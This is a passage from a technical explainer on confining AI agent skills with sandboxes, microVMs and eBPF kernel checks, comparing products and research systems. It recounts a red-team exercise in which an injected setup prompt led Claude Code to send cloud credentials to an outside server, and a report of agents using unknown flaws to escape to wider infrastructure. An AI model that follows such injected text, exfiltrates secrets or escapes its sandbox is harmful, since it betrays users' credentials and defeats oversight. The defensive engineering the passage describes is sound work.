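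Network access also requires a combination of mechanisms. A new network namespace cuts the script off completely, but invoice-upload has to reach one server. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, an open-source tool for confining commands, solves this with a proxy outside the sandbox. On Linux, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, bubblewrap removes the normal network, and a Unix socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) connects the sandbox to the proxy, which can then check the server's name. An optional seccomp filter stops commands from opening other Unix sockets. This is useful because some local services, such as Docker's control socket, can give a program far more access than its sandbox allows.

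### What the products allow by default

On Linux, Codex combined Landlock with seccomp in November 2025, as Willison reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). In March 2026, a change recorded in *codex-linux-sandbox* made bubblewrap the default, still used with seccomp, and kept Landlock as a fallback. One likely reason is that Landlock has trouble with read-only subfolders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands may change the current project but not its .git, .codex and .agents folders. A project can keep its own skills in .agents, so this rule also stops one skill from rewriting another there.

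Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic notes that the restrictions also cover the scripts and programs a command starts. The same sandbox-runtime is available separately, and that version restricts writes more tightly by default.

| Product | Reading | Writing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Almost the whole disk | The project and temporary folders, with protected subfolders | Off |
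| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Almost the whole disk | The working folder and a temporary folder | Asks the first time a command needs a new domain |
| sandbox-runtime | The whole disk, except paths the user denies | A few folders that it needs to run | Off |

These defaults allow much more than the invoice manifest does. Under all three, a skill can read the user's SSH keys, because developers' tools need files from many places and a short list of readable paths would break them. The products rely on the network limits to keep secrets from leaving. Users can narrow the read access, for example by denying `~/.ssh`.

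Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise that shows the risk of broad read access. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions into Claude Code. The prompt also asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The company concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack, because the instructions appeared to come from the user.

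The products also differ in what happens when the sandbox can't work. Codex generally refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the chosen policy. Inside Docker, however, the container may block operations that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI then suggests using the container as the boundary and running Codex without its own sandbox, which lets a malicious project steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. Turning on network access in the standard workspace mode also carries a risk, because commands get unrestricted connections unless the user turns on the proxy too.

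By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, though a setting makes it stop instead. It also has a weaker mode for use inside Docker, which InventiveHQ advises using only when Docker itself provides isolation. Even with the full sandbox, a process outside it decides whether each command runs in the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a click from a tired user, can get a command past that process.

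GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that, before version 0.0.16, sandbox-runtime failed to enforce the network sandbox when the policy listed no allowed domains. Someone who left the list empty to block all network access could get an open network instead.

NVIDIA's OpenShell puts the agent in a sandbox and checks its outbound requests against a policy, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a rival system. Another tool, nono, builds on Landlock and Seatbelt. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) groups nono with sandbox-runtime and objects that such tools confine what an agent runs but don't stop untrusted text from corrupting its long-term memory. The objection is fair, but it applies to any sandbox that works on files and connections.

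Sandboxing clearly helps users who would otherwise have to approve each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many weren't reading them closely. Adding the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

### Giving the skill another kernel

With all the mechanisms so far, the skill makes system calls to the same kernel as the rest of the machine. gVisor puts a second kernel between the skill and that one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that implements much of Linux, so when a skill tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. This slows programs down, especially those that make many system calls. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers in claude.ai.

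A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a small program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest's disk and network. A skill that takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the monitor or the hardware boundary to reach the host. *Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker, a widely used monitor, starts a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

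The separation also causes practical problems. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security tools couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

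Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three microVMs, gVisor and an ordinary container on one server, all with their default settings. They checked whether a program inside each one could reach 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws, and ran 28 checks for details of the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. They also counted published flaws in each underlying engine over two years.

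| Product and engine | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked | Published flaws | Flaws that could cross to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc container) | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11 in the column of reachable features, but Daytona's belong to the host, while many of microsandbox's belong to the guest's own kernel, where a flaw gives the attacker only the guest. Daytona also does worse than a container has to, because it starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual seccomp filter and AppArmor profile.

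The flaw counts also need careful interpretation. Firecracker's filter allows 55 system calls to the host, against 84 for gVisor, yet both of Firecracker's recent flaws could affect the host, although neither came with a demonstration of a full takeover. A tight filter limits the code an attacker can reach but doesn't remove bugs in that code. libkrun's count of zero is weak evidence of safety, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public programme of automated bug-hunting or independent study of it. gVisor's record is the most informative of the five because it has continuous public testing of that kind and no published escape in the period.

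The study assumes one operator running untrusted code on a private machine. It leaves out attacks between customers on a shared machine and attacks that read secrets through processor timing. It also doesn't settle which mechanism to choose on macOS. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but says a comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat model and needs its own study.

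### ClawLess and the hostile agent

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, design for a worse opponent than most products do. They assume that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, and that untrusted material will eventually turn it malicious. Their design runs the agent inside gVisor and gives any script it downloads a second, narrower sandbox. For every file or other resource e, the permissions have to nest:

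P(e, sandbox) ⊆ P(e, agent) ⊆ P(e, monitor)

In ClawLess, a trusted monitor enforces the rules, and more trusted components have more permissions. Running code is an exception, because a more trusted component should run less unknown code. ClawLess therefore treats a ban on running code, NoExecute, as a permission. The agent has NoExecute and the sandbox doesn't, so a downloaded script can run only in the sandbox. Another permission, Visible, lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it. A solver checks each configuration against these rules, and a compiler then translates it into rules for system calls.

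The assumptions are sensible for skills from strangers, but Lu and colleagues report no measurements of the design's speed or of the attacks it stops. The enforcement also has a gap because ClawLess attaches its eBPF programs to the point where system calls enter the kernel. A program there can observe a call but, unlike one on an LSM hook, can't refuse it. gVisor also handles most of the agent's calls itself, so an eBPF program in the host kernel might never receive them.

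Lu and colleagues prefer gVisor to virtual machines partly because they count only one published flaw in gVisor over ten years, compared with 37 in Docker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list seven in gVisor, three of them in the last two years. Lu and colleagues also call virtual machines infeasible in the cloud because deploying them takes high privileges, but *SideKernel* points out that Amazon runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker microVMs. The objection makes more sense for customers who rent a virtual machine, since they may not be able to start another one inside it.

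### Fixing a kernel flaw without waiting for a reboot

The five engines in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study had a total of 11 published flaws in two years, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Many of the kernel flaws need hardware or features that a given machine lacks, but a skill on a shared kernel needs only one that works to escape. In *shirudo*, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki quote a technical report about AI agents that used previously unknown security flaws to gain wider access to infrastructure and reach the internet.

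A new kernel normally takes effect only after a reboot, and rebooting a large fleet is slow. Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities, reboots them on a four-week cycle. When Copy Fail became public, the fix had been in the main Linux code for about a month but hadn't reached the version on most of those servers. Cloudflare's engineers first tried disabling the faulty module, but they found in a test data centre that other software depended on it.

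Overnight, the engineers wrote an eBPF program for the LSM hook that handles socket setup. For the special sockets involved in Copy Fail, it checks the calling executable's path against a short list and refuses any executable that isn't on it. Before turning it on, the engineers measured which programs across the fleet used these sockets and confirmed that only one service legitimately needed them. Fastabend and colleagues say protecting the whole fleet took 26 to 30 hours, which fits Arges and colleagues' timeline from disclosure on the afternoon of 29 April to the following evening. Reboots into a corrected kernel resumed on 4 May. Seccomp and Landlock would have been much less useful here, because an administrator can't simply add their rules to processes that are already running.

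Fastabend and colleagues consider even a day too long when attackers can use language models, and want models to write the defences too. In a first experiment, they had a model write eBPF detectors for 489 serious flaws, and 317 of the detectors loaded and passed their tests. Detectors only report attacks, and so far the team has verified 30 programs that block them. These programs often have to block legitimate uses as well, so people still have to judge whether the protection is worth the disruption.

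An attacker who becomes administrator could also unload a protective eBPF program or load a hostile one. Fastabend and colleagues propose starting the protection early in boot and accepting only programs with a valid signature. The kernel would hold the signing keys on a keyring that it seals during startup, so even an administrator couldn't add a key later. A security chip would record every program loaded or removed. Recent kernel changes provide the keyring and a signed loader, but the signature doesn't yet cover attaching a program to its hook, which ordinary software still does. A finished version would stop a skill that had gained administrator rights from switching off the checks on its own manifest. It wouldn't help against an attacker who could run code inside the kernel.

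Products with stronger isolation can also lag behind on fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. But arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days, and self-hosted E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation in the study, had all the current fixes for its engine.

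### Choosing for a laptop, a shared server and unknown skills

The choice depends mainly on who has checked the skill and who else could be harmed if it escaped its sandbox. The steps below start with the most dangerous case.

1. If nobody trustworthy has reviewed the skill, run it in a microVM and delete the machine afterwards. Copy in only the files the task needs, keep credentials outside, and send all traffic through a proxy with a list of allowed servers.
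2. If the skill has passed a review but other people use the same server, give each user's agent its own microVM. Use gVisor where hardware virtualisation isn't available.
3. If the skill has passed a review and runs on a developer's own laptop, use bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. Deny access to folders with credentials, and either leave the network off or use a proxy.
4. If permissions have to differ between skills or change during a session, add eBPF rules on LSM hooks in the Linux kernel that runs the skill.
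5. In every case, set the harness to stop if the sandbox can't start, and make someone responsible for installing updates.

On a laptop, the lighter sandbox starts quickly and works with the developer's existing tools, but a kernel flaw would expose the whole machine. That risk is more acceptable for a skill the developer has read than for one from a marketplace, where a popular listing can turn malicious after an update. On a Mac, step 4 requires a Linux virtual machine, because the macOS kernel doesn't run eBPF programs.

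On a shared server, an administrator can load AppArmor profiles and eBPF programs for all users. These are worth adding even around a microVM, since they can restrict the virtual machine monitor if a guest breaks into it. They don't replace the microVM's separate kernel, because a single flaw in a shared kernel could expose every user's files.

All ten host details that Daytona leaked came from sharing the host's kernel or from its disk listings. Some, such as the kernel version, can help an attacker work out which flaws a server still has.

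For unknown skills, where the rules are enforced matters as much as what they contain. The host kernel handles requests from the virtual machine monitor, which don't identify the guest program that caused them. The manifest's checks on individual programs therefore have to run in the guest kernel, where a skill that gains administrator rights might disable them. Limits on which folders the guest receives and which servers it can reach should be enforced outside the guest. In Cowork's design, Anthropic enforces two of the six main isolation mechanisms outside the guest kernel, so that they still hold if the agent gains full control of the virtual machine.

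## Turning a manifest into eBPF checks

The invoice-upload manifest names a folder, a program and a web host, but the kernel works with inodes, processes and numerical addresses. To enforce the manifest with eBPF, a compiler has to translate the names into these values before the skill starts. Small programs inside the kernel then look up the values at each operation.

### Loading and checking an eBPF program

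A developer writes an eBPF program in restricted C and compiles it to bytecode. A privileged process passes the bytecode to the kernel through the bpf system call, and the kernel's verifier tries to prove that the program can't harm the machine. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, an accepted program becomes native machine code and runs in kernel mode, so a faulty one could corrupt memory, leak secrets or freeze the system.

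The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes verification in two steps. The verifier first maps the program's branches and rejects code that can never run. It then simulates the program along every possible path, tracking the type and range of each value. If a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It skips a path only if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point.

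Two of the verifier's rules affect how a manifest check is written. The program must test whether a table lookup found anything before it uses the result. It must also provably finish. Since Linux 5.3 it may contain loops, but every pass through a loop counts towards a limit of one million examined instructions. A check that climbs from a file to its parent folders therefore needs a fixed maximum number of steps.

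The verifier protects the kernel, not the user's files. A program that allows every operation is perfectly safe by its rules.

eBPF programs keep their data in BPF maps, which the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF maps* defines as storage for sharing data between the kernel and user space. The same programs can therefore serve every skill, and the loader only has to write new map entries. Some maps attach a value to a process or an inode. According to eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_INODE_STORAGE*, the kernel removes a value attached to an inode when the inode is deleted. Otherwise, because file systems reuse inode numbers, a leftover permission could apply to an unrelated new file.

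### Tracepoints and LSM hooks

A verified program does nothing until someone attaches it to an event. At a tracepoint, a fixed place in the kernel, a program can record what is happening, but its return value doesn't stop the operation. The kernel calls an LSM hook before acting, so a program attached there can refuse the operation. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, returning zero allows the operation and returning an error code refuses it. For programs attached only to a particular cgroup, a kernel grouping of processes, one allows and zero refuses, so a developer can't move a check between the two forms unchanged.

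When several programs share a hook, each receives the previous program's result. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) returns immediately if that result was a refusal, so that it doesn't undo the earlier decision.

An eBPF program that checks file names at the system-call tracepoint has the same problem that a seccomp filter would have if it followed pointers. After the program accepts the name of an invoice, another thread can replace the name with the path of the user's SSH key before the kernel copies it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A symbolic link, which redirects one name to another file, allows a similar attack without changing the name.

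The `file_open` LSM hook avoids both problems because it runs after the kernel has found the actual file. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes Argus, a system that uses tracepoints to record operations it lets proceed and LSM hooks to handle those it may have to stop.

### Compiling the invoice manifest

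The compiler runs as part of the trusted loader, before any of the skill's code. For invoice-upload it would work through these steps:

1. Fill in the placeholders. The user has chosen `/home/ana/invoices`, and the loader supplies the skill's own folder and the folders that Python needs.
2. Follow any symbolic links to the real files. On many systems `/usr/bin/python3` is a link to a program with a version number in its name.
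3. Replace each path with a pair, (device, inode). The device number identifies the file system, because two file systems can use the same inode number.
4. Set the rights as bits, with read = 1, modify = 2 and delete = 4. A folder with read and modify would get 3. The manifest's "list" and "read" both become the read bit, since a program lists a folder by opening it for reading.
5. Put the Python program's key in a separate map of programs that the skill may start.
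6. Look up the accounting service's addresses and store each one with port 443.
7. Attach the skill's number to its first process, which stays blocked until all the entries are in place.

The result is a handful of map entries, shown here with invented numbers:

| Map | Key | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | (8:2, 524301) | 1 | Read the invoice folder |
| Files | (8:2, 524877) | 1 | Read the skill's folder |
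| Files | (8:2, 131090) | 1 | Read Python's library folder |
| Programs | (8:2, 131072) | Allowed | Start Python |
| Destinations | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Allowed | Connect to the accounting service |
| Processes | The skill's first process | Skill 7 | Apply skill 7's entries |

If several skills run at once, each key also needs the skill's number.

Each hook requires a particular right. Kashyap and colleagues require the modify right to open a file for writing, truncate it or change its attributes. Creating a file requires modify on its parent folder, and removing or replacing a file requires delete. Argus doesn't block reads this way, but the invoice manifest needs a read check too, because its main purpose is to keep the script away from other files.

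A hook called `bprm_check_security` runs whenever a process tries to start a program. The programs map lists only Python for this skill, so the hook blocks every other program. Python could still start a second copy of itself, so the hook can set a flag on the process the first time and block any later start.

The table has one entry for the invoice folder and none for the invoices inside it. When the agent opens a file, the eBPF program checks the file and then each parent folder until it finds an entry, so a new invoice automatically gets the folder's rights. A compiler could instead list every file, which would make each lookup quick, but the list would be long for Python's libraries and would miss invoices added later. Kashyap and colleagues use the parent search and also keep a separate map of files that the agent created during the session. The agent has every right on those files.

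A rule keyed to an inode still applies after the file is renamed, but it doesn't apply to a new inode with the same contents. Many editors create a new inode when they save a document, because they write a new file and rename it over the old one. If the manifest allows one file, the skill loses access to it after the save, which is inconvenient but safe. If the manifest forbids one file, the replacement is unprotected. A rule on the folder handles both cases.

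Hard links can let a skill bypass folder rules. A hard link is a second name for the same inode, possibly in a different folder. If a skill could create a hard link to the SSH key inside the invoice folder, the check would follow the new name's parent folders up to the invoice folder and allow the read. Invoice-upload can't create the link because it has no write access, but a compiler has to block such links for skills that do. Kashyap and colleagues say that inode keys prevent hard-link attacks, which is true of rules on individual files. But the hooks they list don't include the one for creating links, so their folder rules may be vulnerable.

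### One file allowed and one refused

The program below is a simplified version of the check on opening files. `skill_of_current_process`, `rights_wanted` and `find_rights` each stand for several lines of real code.

```c
SEC("lsm/file_open")
int BPF_PROG(check_open, struct file *file, int ret)
{
    if (ret != 0)
        return ret;                    /* already refused */

    struct skill *s = skill_of_current_process();
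    if (!s)
        return 0;                      /* not part of any skill */

    u32 wanted = rights_wanted(file);  /* read, modify or both */
    struct dentry *d = file->f_path.dentry;

    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++) {
        u32 *granted = find_rights(s, d);  /* by device and inode */
        if (granted && (*granted & wanted) == wanted)
            return 0;
        if (d == d->d_parent)
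            break;                     /* top of the file system */
        d = d->d_parent;
    }
    return -EPERM;
}
```

Suppose upload.py opens `/home/ana/invoices/november.csv` for reading. The kernel resolves the name to inode 524410 on device 8:2 and calls the hook. The current process belongs to skill 7, and reading requires right 1. The map has no entry for 524410, so the program moves to the parent folder, inode 524301, and finds the value 1. Since 1 & 1 = 1, it returns zero, and the kernel completes the open. The hook can only take access away, so if Ana's account couldn't already read the file, the map entry wouldn't grant access.

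Now suppose the script tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The program looks up the key file, then `.ssh`, Ana's home folder and the folders above it, and finds no entry for any of them. It returns the error code `-EPERM`, the kernel abandons the open, and Python raises a PermissionError with the message "Operation not permitted". The script never receives a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file, so it can't read the key. A symbolic link in the invoice folder that points to the key resolves to the same inode, so opening it fails too.

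The hook runs when a process opens a file, so it doesn't cover files that were already open. A shell can open a file and pass the descriptor to the program it starts. The loader should close every descriptor the skill doesn't need, or add a check on the `file_permission` hook, which runs when a process reads or writes.

The early `return 0` lets a process without a skill number open anything, which is necessary for the rest of the machine to work. But if the loader failed to attach the number to the invoice script, the script would also run without restrictions.

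### ContractWarden's contract and gate

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe a working system with this general structure. Its policy is a contract that assigns one of three values to each file or folder on a declared list:

contract: declared assets → {allow, deny, no_egress}

"Allow" adds no restriction, and "deny" blocks access. "No_egress" lets a process use the asset locally but then stops it from sending anything over the network. This restriction also spreads to other processes and files. A language model may propose the values, but a person must confirm each one. The model receives the assets' names and descriptions, and the control software matches its answers to the real paths. The software rejects a contract that omits an asset, lists one twice or includes an unknown one.

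In the kernel, each running task has a position from 0 to 63. The map entry for a file contains 64 bits for "deny" and another 64 for "no_egress", one for each position. A process also carries a set of task bits, and the kernel refuses a file operation if

task bits of the process & deny bits of the file ≠ 0.

Adding or removing one task's rule changes only that task's bit, so several tasks can have different rules for the same file.

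The main attachment points cover files and sockets:

| Attachment point | Use in ContractWarden |
|---|---|
| `file_open` | Checks access to files |
| `file_permission` | Checks pipes, and writes to a socket through an ordinary file call |
| `inode_create` | Refuses new files in protected folders |
| `path_truncate`, `inode_unlink`, `inode_rename` | Refuse shortening, deleting and renaming, including renaming over a protected file |
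| `socket_create`, `socket_connect`, `socket_sendmsg` | Refuse network use when a process is under no_egress |
| `socket_recvmsg` | Passes restrictions on to the receiver of local messages |
| `sched_process_fork`, `sched_process_exit` | Copies the state to children; records exits |

For folders, ContractWarden uses both of the methods described above. It lists the files that exist when the contract is installed and climbs through parent folders for files created later. Listing helps with "deny" rules because an existing file, such as an SSH key, gets its own entry, so the rule still applies if someone opens the file through a hard link elsewhere.

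The loader rejects any contract that expands to more than 4,096 keys. The climb through parent folders stops at 32. An allowlist like the invoice manifest refuses a file beyond that depth, which is safe. ContractWarden instead lists what is denied, so a new file too deep inside a denied folder has no protection. Task positions also run out. Files may keep a task's bit after the task has ended, so Cui and colleagues say a position can't be safely reused without further tracking, which the prototype doesn't have.

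The most useful part of the design for skill manifests is its gate. If the loader started the script first and installed the rules a moment later, the script could read a secret in between. ContractWarden's launcher avoids this as follows:

1. The launcher creates a child process that waits on a special file descriptor, without running any of the task's code.
2. It obtains a pidfd, a handle that refers to that exact process. An ordinary process ID can pass to a different process later.
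3. It sends the pidfd and the contract to a privileged background service over an authenticated local channel.
4. The service checks the sender and the process, installs the file rules, attaches the task's state and reads the state back from the kernel.
5. The launcher opens the gate, and the task starts.

If any step fails, the child stays blocked and the service undoes the changes it has made. The service writes map entries one at a time, so a task that is already running could briefly be checked against a half-updated set of rules. Cui and colleagues suggest preparing the new rules in a second map and switching to it with a single write.

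ContractWarden couldn't enforce the whole invoice manifest, because it protects only declared assets, while the manifest forbids everything it doesn't list. ContractWarden also has no list of permitted destinations, so marking the invoices `no_egress` would block the upload, and marking them `allow` would let the script send them anywhere. Cui and colleagues recommend using a container or Landlock for the general limit and ContractWarden for particular assets.

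### Host names and network addresses

The hook for new connections receives only an address and a port, so the loader's helper has to resolve api.ledger.example to addresses, which can change while the skill is running. Some programs send data without connecting first and put the destination in each message, so the hook for sending needs the same check.

One solution is to record the addresses when a program looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS). Argus looks up each permitted host itself and attaches a probe to getaddrinfo, the standard library function that programs call to look up names. When the agent looks up a permitted name, the probe captures the result and Argus adds the address to its map. The connection may arrive before Argus has processed the result, so Argus finishes any pending updates and checks again before treating the address as unknown.

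However, the captured result comes from the agent's own memory, so a hostile program might be able to forge it. A program can also look up names without getaddrinfo. Argus would then pause the connection and have a language model decide whether to allow it, unless Argus's own lookup had found the same address. A safer design for skills from strangers would make the loader's helper the only DNS server the skill can reach. The helper would answer only for names in the manifest and add each address to the map before replying. This would also stop a skill from smuggling data out inside the names it looks up, which is possible if it can query any server.

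Recording addresses still doesn't distinguish two sites that share an address. A proxy can distinguish them because the client's request to it includes the hostname. The destinations map then needs only one entry, the proxy's address, and the proxy compares the requested name with the manifest. A program that ignores its proxy settings gets an error instead of a direct connection. The manifest also limits the skill to POST requests. To enforce that, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so the skill's software must trust a certificate that the proxy provides.

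eBPF can also redirect traffic to a proxy without the program's cooperation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, propose a design that does this. Each agent runs in its own confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read, and eBPF programs at its boundary send all traffic to a guard proxy on the same host. The agent makes an ordinary connection and needs no changes. For each connection, the guard records which sandbox it came from, the addresses and port, the permissions requested and an expiry time.

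Grimlock is mainly designed for agents that talk to each other on different machines. The guards on the two hosts set up an encrypted connection and derive a value from it:

cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)

TLS is the usual protocol for encrypted web connections. The ctx value contains a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the requested permissions. The receiving guard returns hardware evidence of which software it is running, tied to a hash of cb. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a short-lived token for that connection. A copied token wouldn't work on another connection, because cb would be different. The receiving guard passes the data to its agent only after checking the token.

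This requires a guard at both ends, so it wouldn't suit invoice-upload unless the accounting service installed one. Wu and colleagues' paper is three pages long, includes no measurements, and doesn't say which eBPF hooks do the redirecting. For a single skill that contacts an ordinary web service, a proxy with a list of hosts is simpler.

### Following child processes

The manifest applies to the skill's whole process tree, so its checks must cover every child process. Argus keeps a map of the process IDs it monitors, starting with the agent and any existing children. A program on the fork tracepoint adds each new child of a monitored process, and another removes processes when they exit. The other programs first look up the current process and stop if it isn't in the map, so they add little work for the rest of the machine.

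ContractWarden attaches its state to each process and copies it to each child. All of a process's threads share the same state, and starting a different program doesn't clear it. If ContractWarden used a fixed-size map of process IDs instead, the map could fill up, and the next child would run unchecked because a program on the fork tracepoint can't refuse the fork. Storage attached to processes has no fixed number of entries, according to eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_TASK_STORAGE*, and the kernel deletes each entry when its process ends.

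A skill may also get a process outside its tree to act for it. If it asks the Docker service to start a container or adds a job to the user's scheduler, the new process is a child of that service, so it doesn't have the skill's restrictions. The checks therefore have to block the connection to Docker's local socket and the write to the scheduler's file, which a default-deny policy does.

### Denying, killing, notifying and holding

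An eBPF program can respond to a forbidden operation in several ways, and only some of them prevent it.

| Response | What happens | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | An LSM hook returns an error | Before the effect |
| Hold | The process stops until a verdict arrives | Before the effect |
| Terminate | The kernel kills the process | After the effect, for most file changes |
| Notify | The user or agent gets a message | Doesn't prevent the effect |

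ActPlane offers blocking, killing and notification. Its "block" rules use LSM hooks, while its "kill" rules use tracepoints. Zheng and colleagues state that the kill comes after the operation. Notifications tell the agent what to do next, such as regenerating code before a commit.

An eBPF check that kills a process often protects less than one that returns an error. Haesbaert, in *Signaling from within*, tested what happens when an eBPF program sends SIGKILL, the signal that ends a process, during a system call. The process always died, but its calls to delete, rename or shorten a file or change its permissions still took effect on all four file systems tested. A process killed while creating a file left an empty file behind.

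The kernel can't end a process in the middle of a system call, because the process may hold locks that other software needs. It acts on a kill signal just before returning to the program, by which time the call has usually done its work. Three of the four file systems stopped ordinary writes because they check for a fatal signal before starting one. The fourth, Btrfs, doesn't check, and after about a minute of repeated attempts with several threads, Haesbaert could even write to a file whose opening had triggered the kill.

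The delay matters less when a process starts a program. If the signal arrives while the kernel is loading git, the kernel handles it before git runs its first instruction. An ActPlane rule that kills "git commit" can therefore still prevent the commit.

Tetragon, a general-purpose eBPF engine for monitoring and enforcement, gives its users the same choice. A policy selects a kernel function, conditions on its arguments or on the calling process, and an action, and Tetragon checks the conditions inside the kernel. Tetragon's *Enforcement* warns that sending SIGKILL during a write doesn't guarantee that the data stays out of the file. To prevent the write, it recommends also overriding the function's return value, which skips the function and returns an error to the caller. Overriding generally works only for system calls and security checks. Tetragon could enforce much of a skill manifest,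 but a harness would first have to translate the manifest into Tetragon's policy format.

Some decisions take too long for a hook. An eBPF program can't look up a host name, question a language model or wait for a person to answer. Argus deals with this by holding the operation:

1. The LSM program finds no matching permission and sends a request to Argus's background service.
2. It sends SIGSTOP, which pauses every thread of the process, and returns a special code that tells the kernel to restart the system call later. The operation hasn't happened yet.
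3. The service decides. If it approves, it adds a permission to the map, which in some cases is valid only once, and wakes the process.
4. The kernel restarts the call, the hook finds the permission, and the operation goes ahead.
5. If the service refuses, it kills the paused process and its children. The main agent continues, and it can try another approach when it gets the failed command's exit status.

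Here the hook has already stopped the operation, so the kill comes in time. If another process in the skill woke the paused one early, the restarted call would go through the same check again. Argus also kills a process if its verdict is late, and if the service stops, paused processes stay paused. By default, Argus ends the agent after ten kills in a session, which limits how often an injected instruction can be used to probe the rules.

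Argus holds only network transmissions, changes outside the working folder, deletion or replacement of older files, and signals to processes outside the process tree. It lets file reads proceed and evaluates them afterwards. That is practical for an agent that reads hundreds of source files, but the invoice manifest should deny unlisted reads immediately. Holding an operation would suit a manifest entry that requires the harness to ask the user, provided the user answers before the program times out.

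### Conditions for the checks to work

The skill must not be able to change the checks. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, and Kashyap and colleagues require the agent to run without CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON, CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Together, these let a process load eBPF programs, trace the kernel, perform most administrative tasks and interfere with other processes. The service that manages the maps runs under a different user account, outside the agent's process tree. On a laptop where the user can become administrator without a password, a skill could gain all of these powers with one command. Setting the no_new_privs flag before the skill starts prevents this.

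The kernel, the eBPF programs and the compiler must also work correctly. Zheng and colleagues leave ActPlane's compiler out of their trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs weaken only the agent's own rules. That reasoning doesn't apply to a manifest. If the compiler resolves `${invoices}` to Ana's whole home folder, the kernel will enforce that rule and let the skill read her SSH keys.

Setup has to fail closed, so the skill doesn't start if anything goes wrong. The gate handles most failures, but the loader also has to check that the kernel supports the hooks. Engineering Everything with eBPF's *Linux Security Module (LSM)* explains that the kernel must be built with BPF LSM support and that "bpf" has to appear in `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, the list of active security modules. If "bpf" is missing, the loader should stop rather than fall back to tracepoints and SIGKILL, which often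 act too late.

Losing an audit record must never cause a forbidden operation to be allowed. eBPF programs report events through a buffer of limited size, which a skill can fill by performing thousands of harmless operations. ContractWarden doesn't use its buffer to make decisions, so filling it loses audit records but doesn't affect what is allowed. Argus holds some kinds of operation while it requests a decision from its service through the buffer. If it can't record the request, it refuses the operation, so a skill that floods the buffer blocks its own work.

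The rules also have to stay in place as long as any of the skill's processes are running. A script can start a background process and exit, and the harness may then report that the task is finished. ContractWarden puts the process tree in a cgroup and removes the task's rules only when the cgroup is empty.

The eBPF programs must also outlast the software that loaded them, because the kernel normally detaches a program once nothing holds a reference to it. Tetragon's *Persistent enforcement* describes an option that pins the policy in a special file system so that it stays active after Tetragon exits. When Tetragon restarts, it sets up the new policy before removing the old one. A skill loader should do the same, or a crash in the loader could remove every restriction while the skill is still running.

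## Enforcing rules about data flow and the order of actions

Suppose a skill called config-check looks for missing settings in a project's `.env` file, which also contains the project's passwords. The skill downloads the current list of settings from the vendor's website, so its manifest lets it read `.env` and connect to that site. The user accepts both permissions as long as the passwords stay on the machine.

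The manifest checks can't enforce that condition, because each one covers only a single operation. Opening `.env` is fine, and so is sending a request to the vendor, but combining them can cause harm, for example if an injected instruction tells the agent to post the passwords in the vendor's public support forum. To stop this, the kernel has to keep a record of what each process may already have read.

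### Tracking a secret with labels

A label is a mark on a process or file showing that information from a given source may have reached it. ContractWarden uses labels to enforce its `no_egress` rules. It gives every process, file and pipe x a state with two parts:

S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩

L(x) is the set of task bits, which determines whose rules apply. E(x) is a single bit, and the kernel blocks any process whose E is 1 from using the network.

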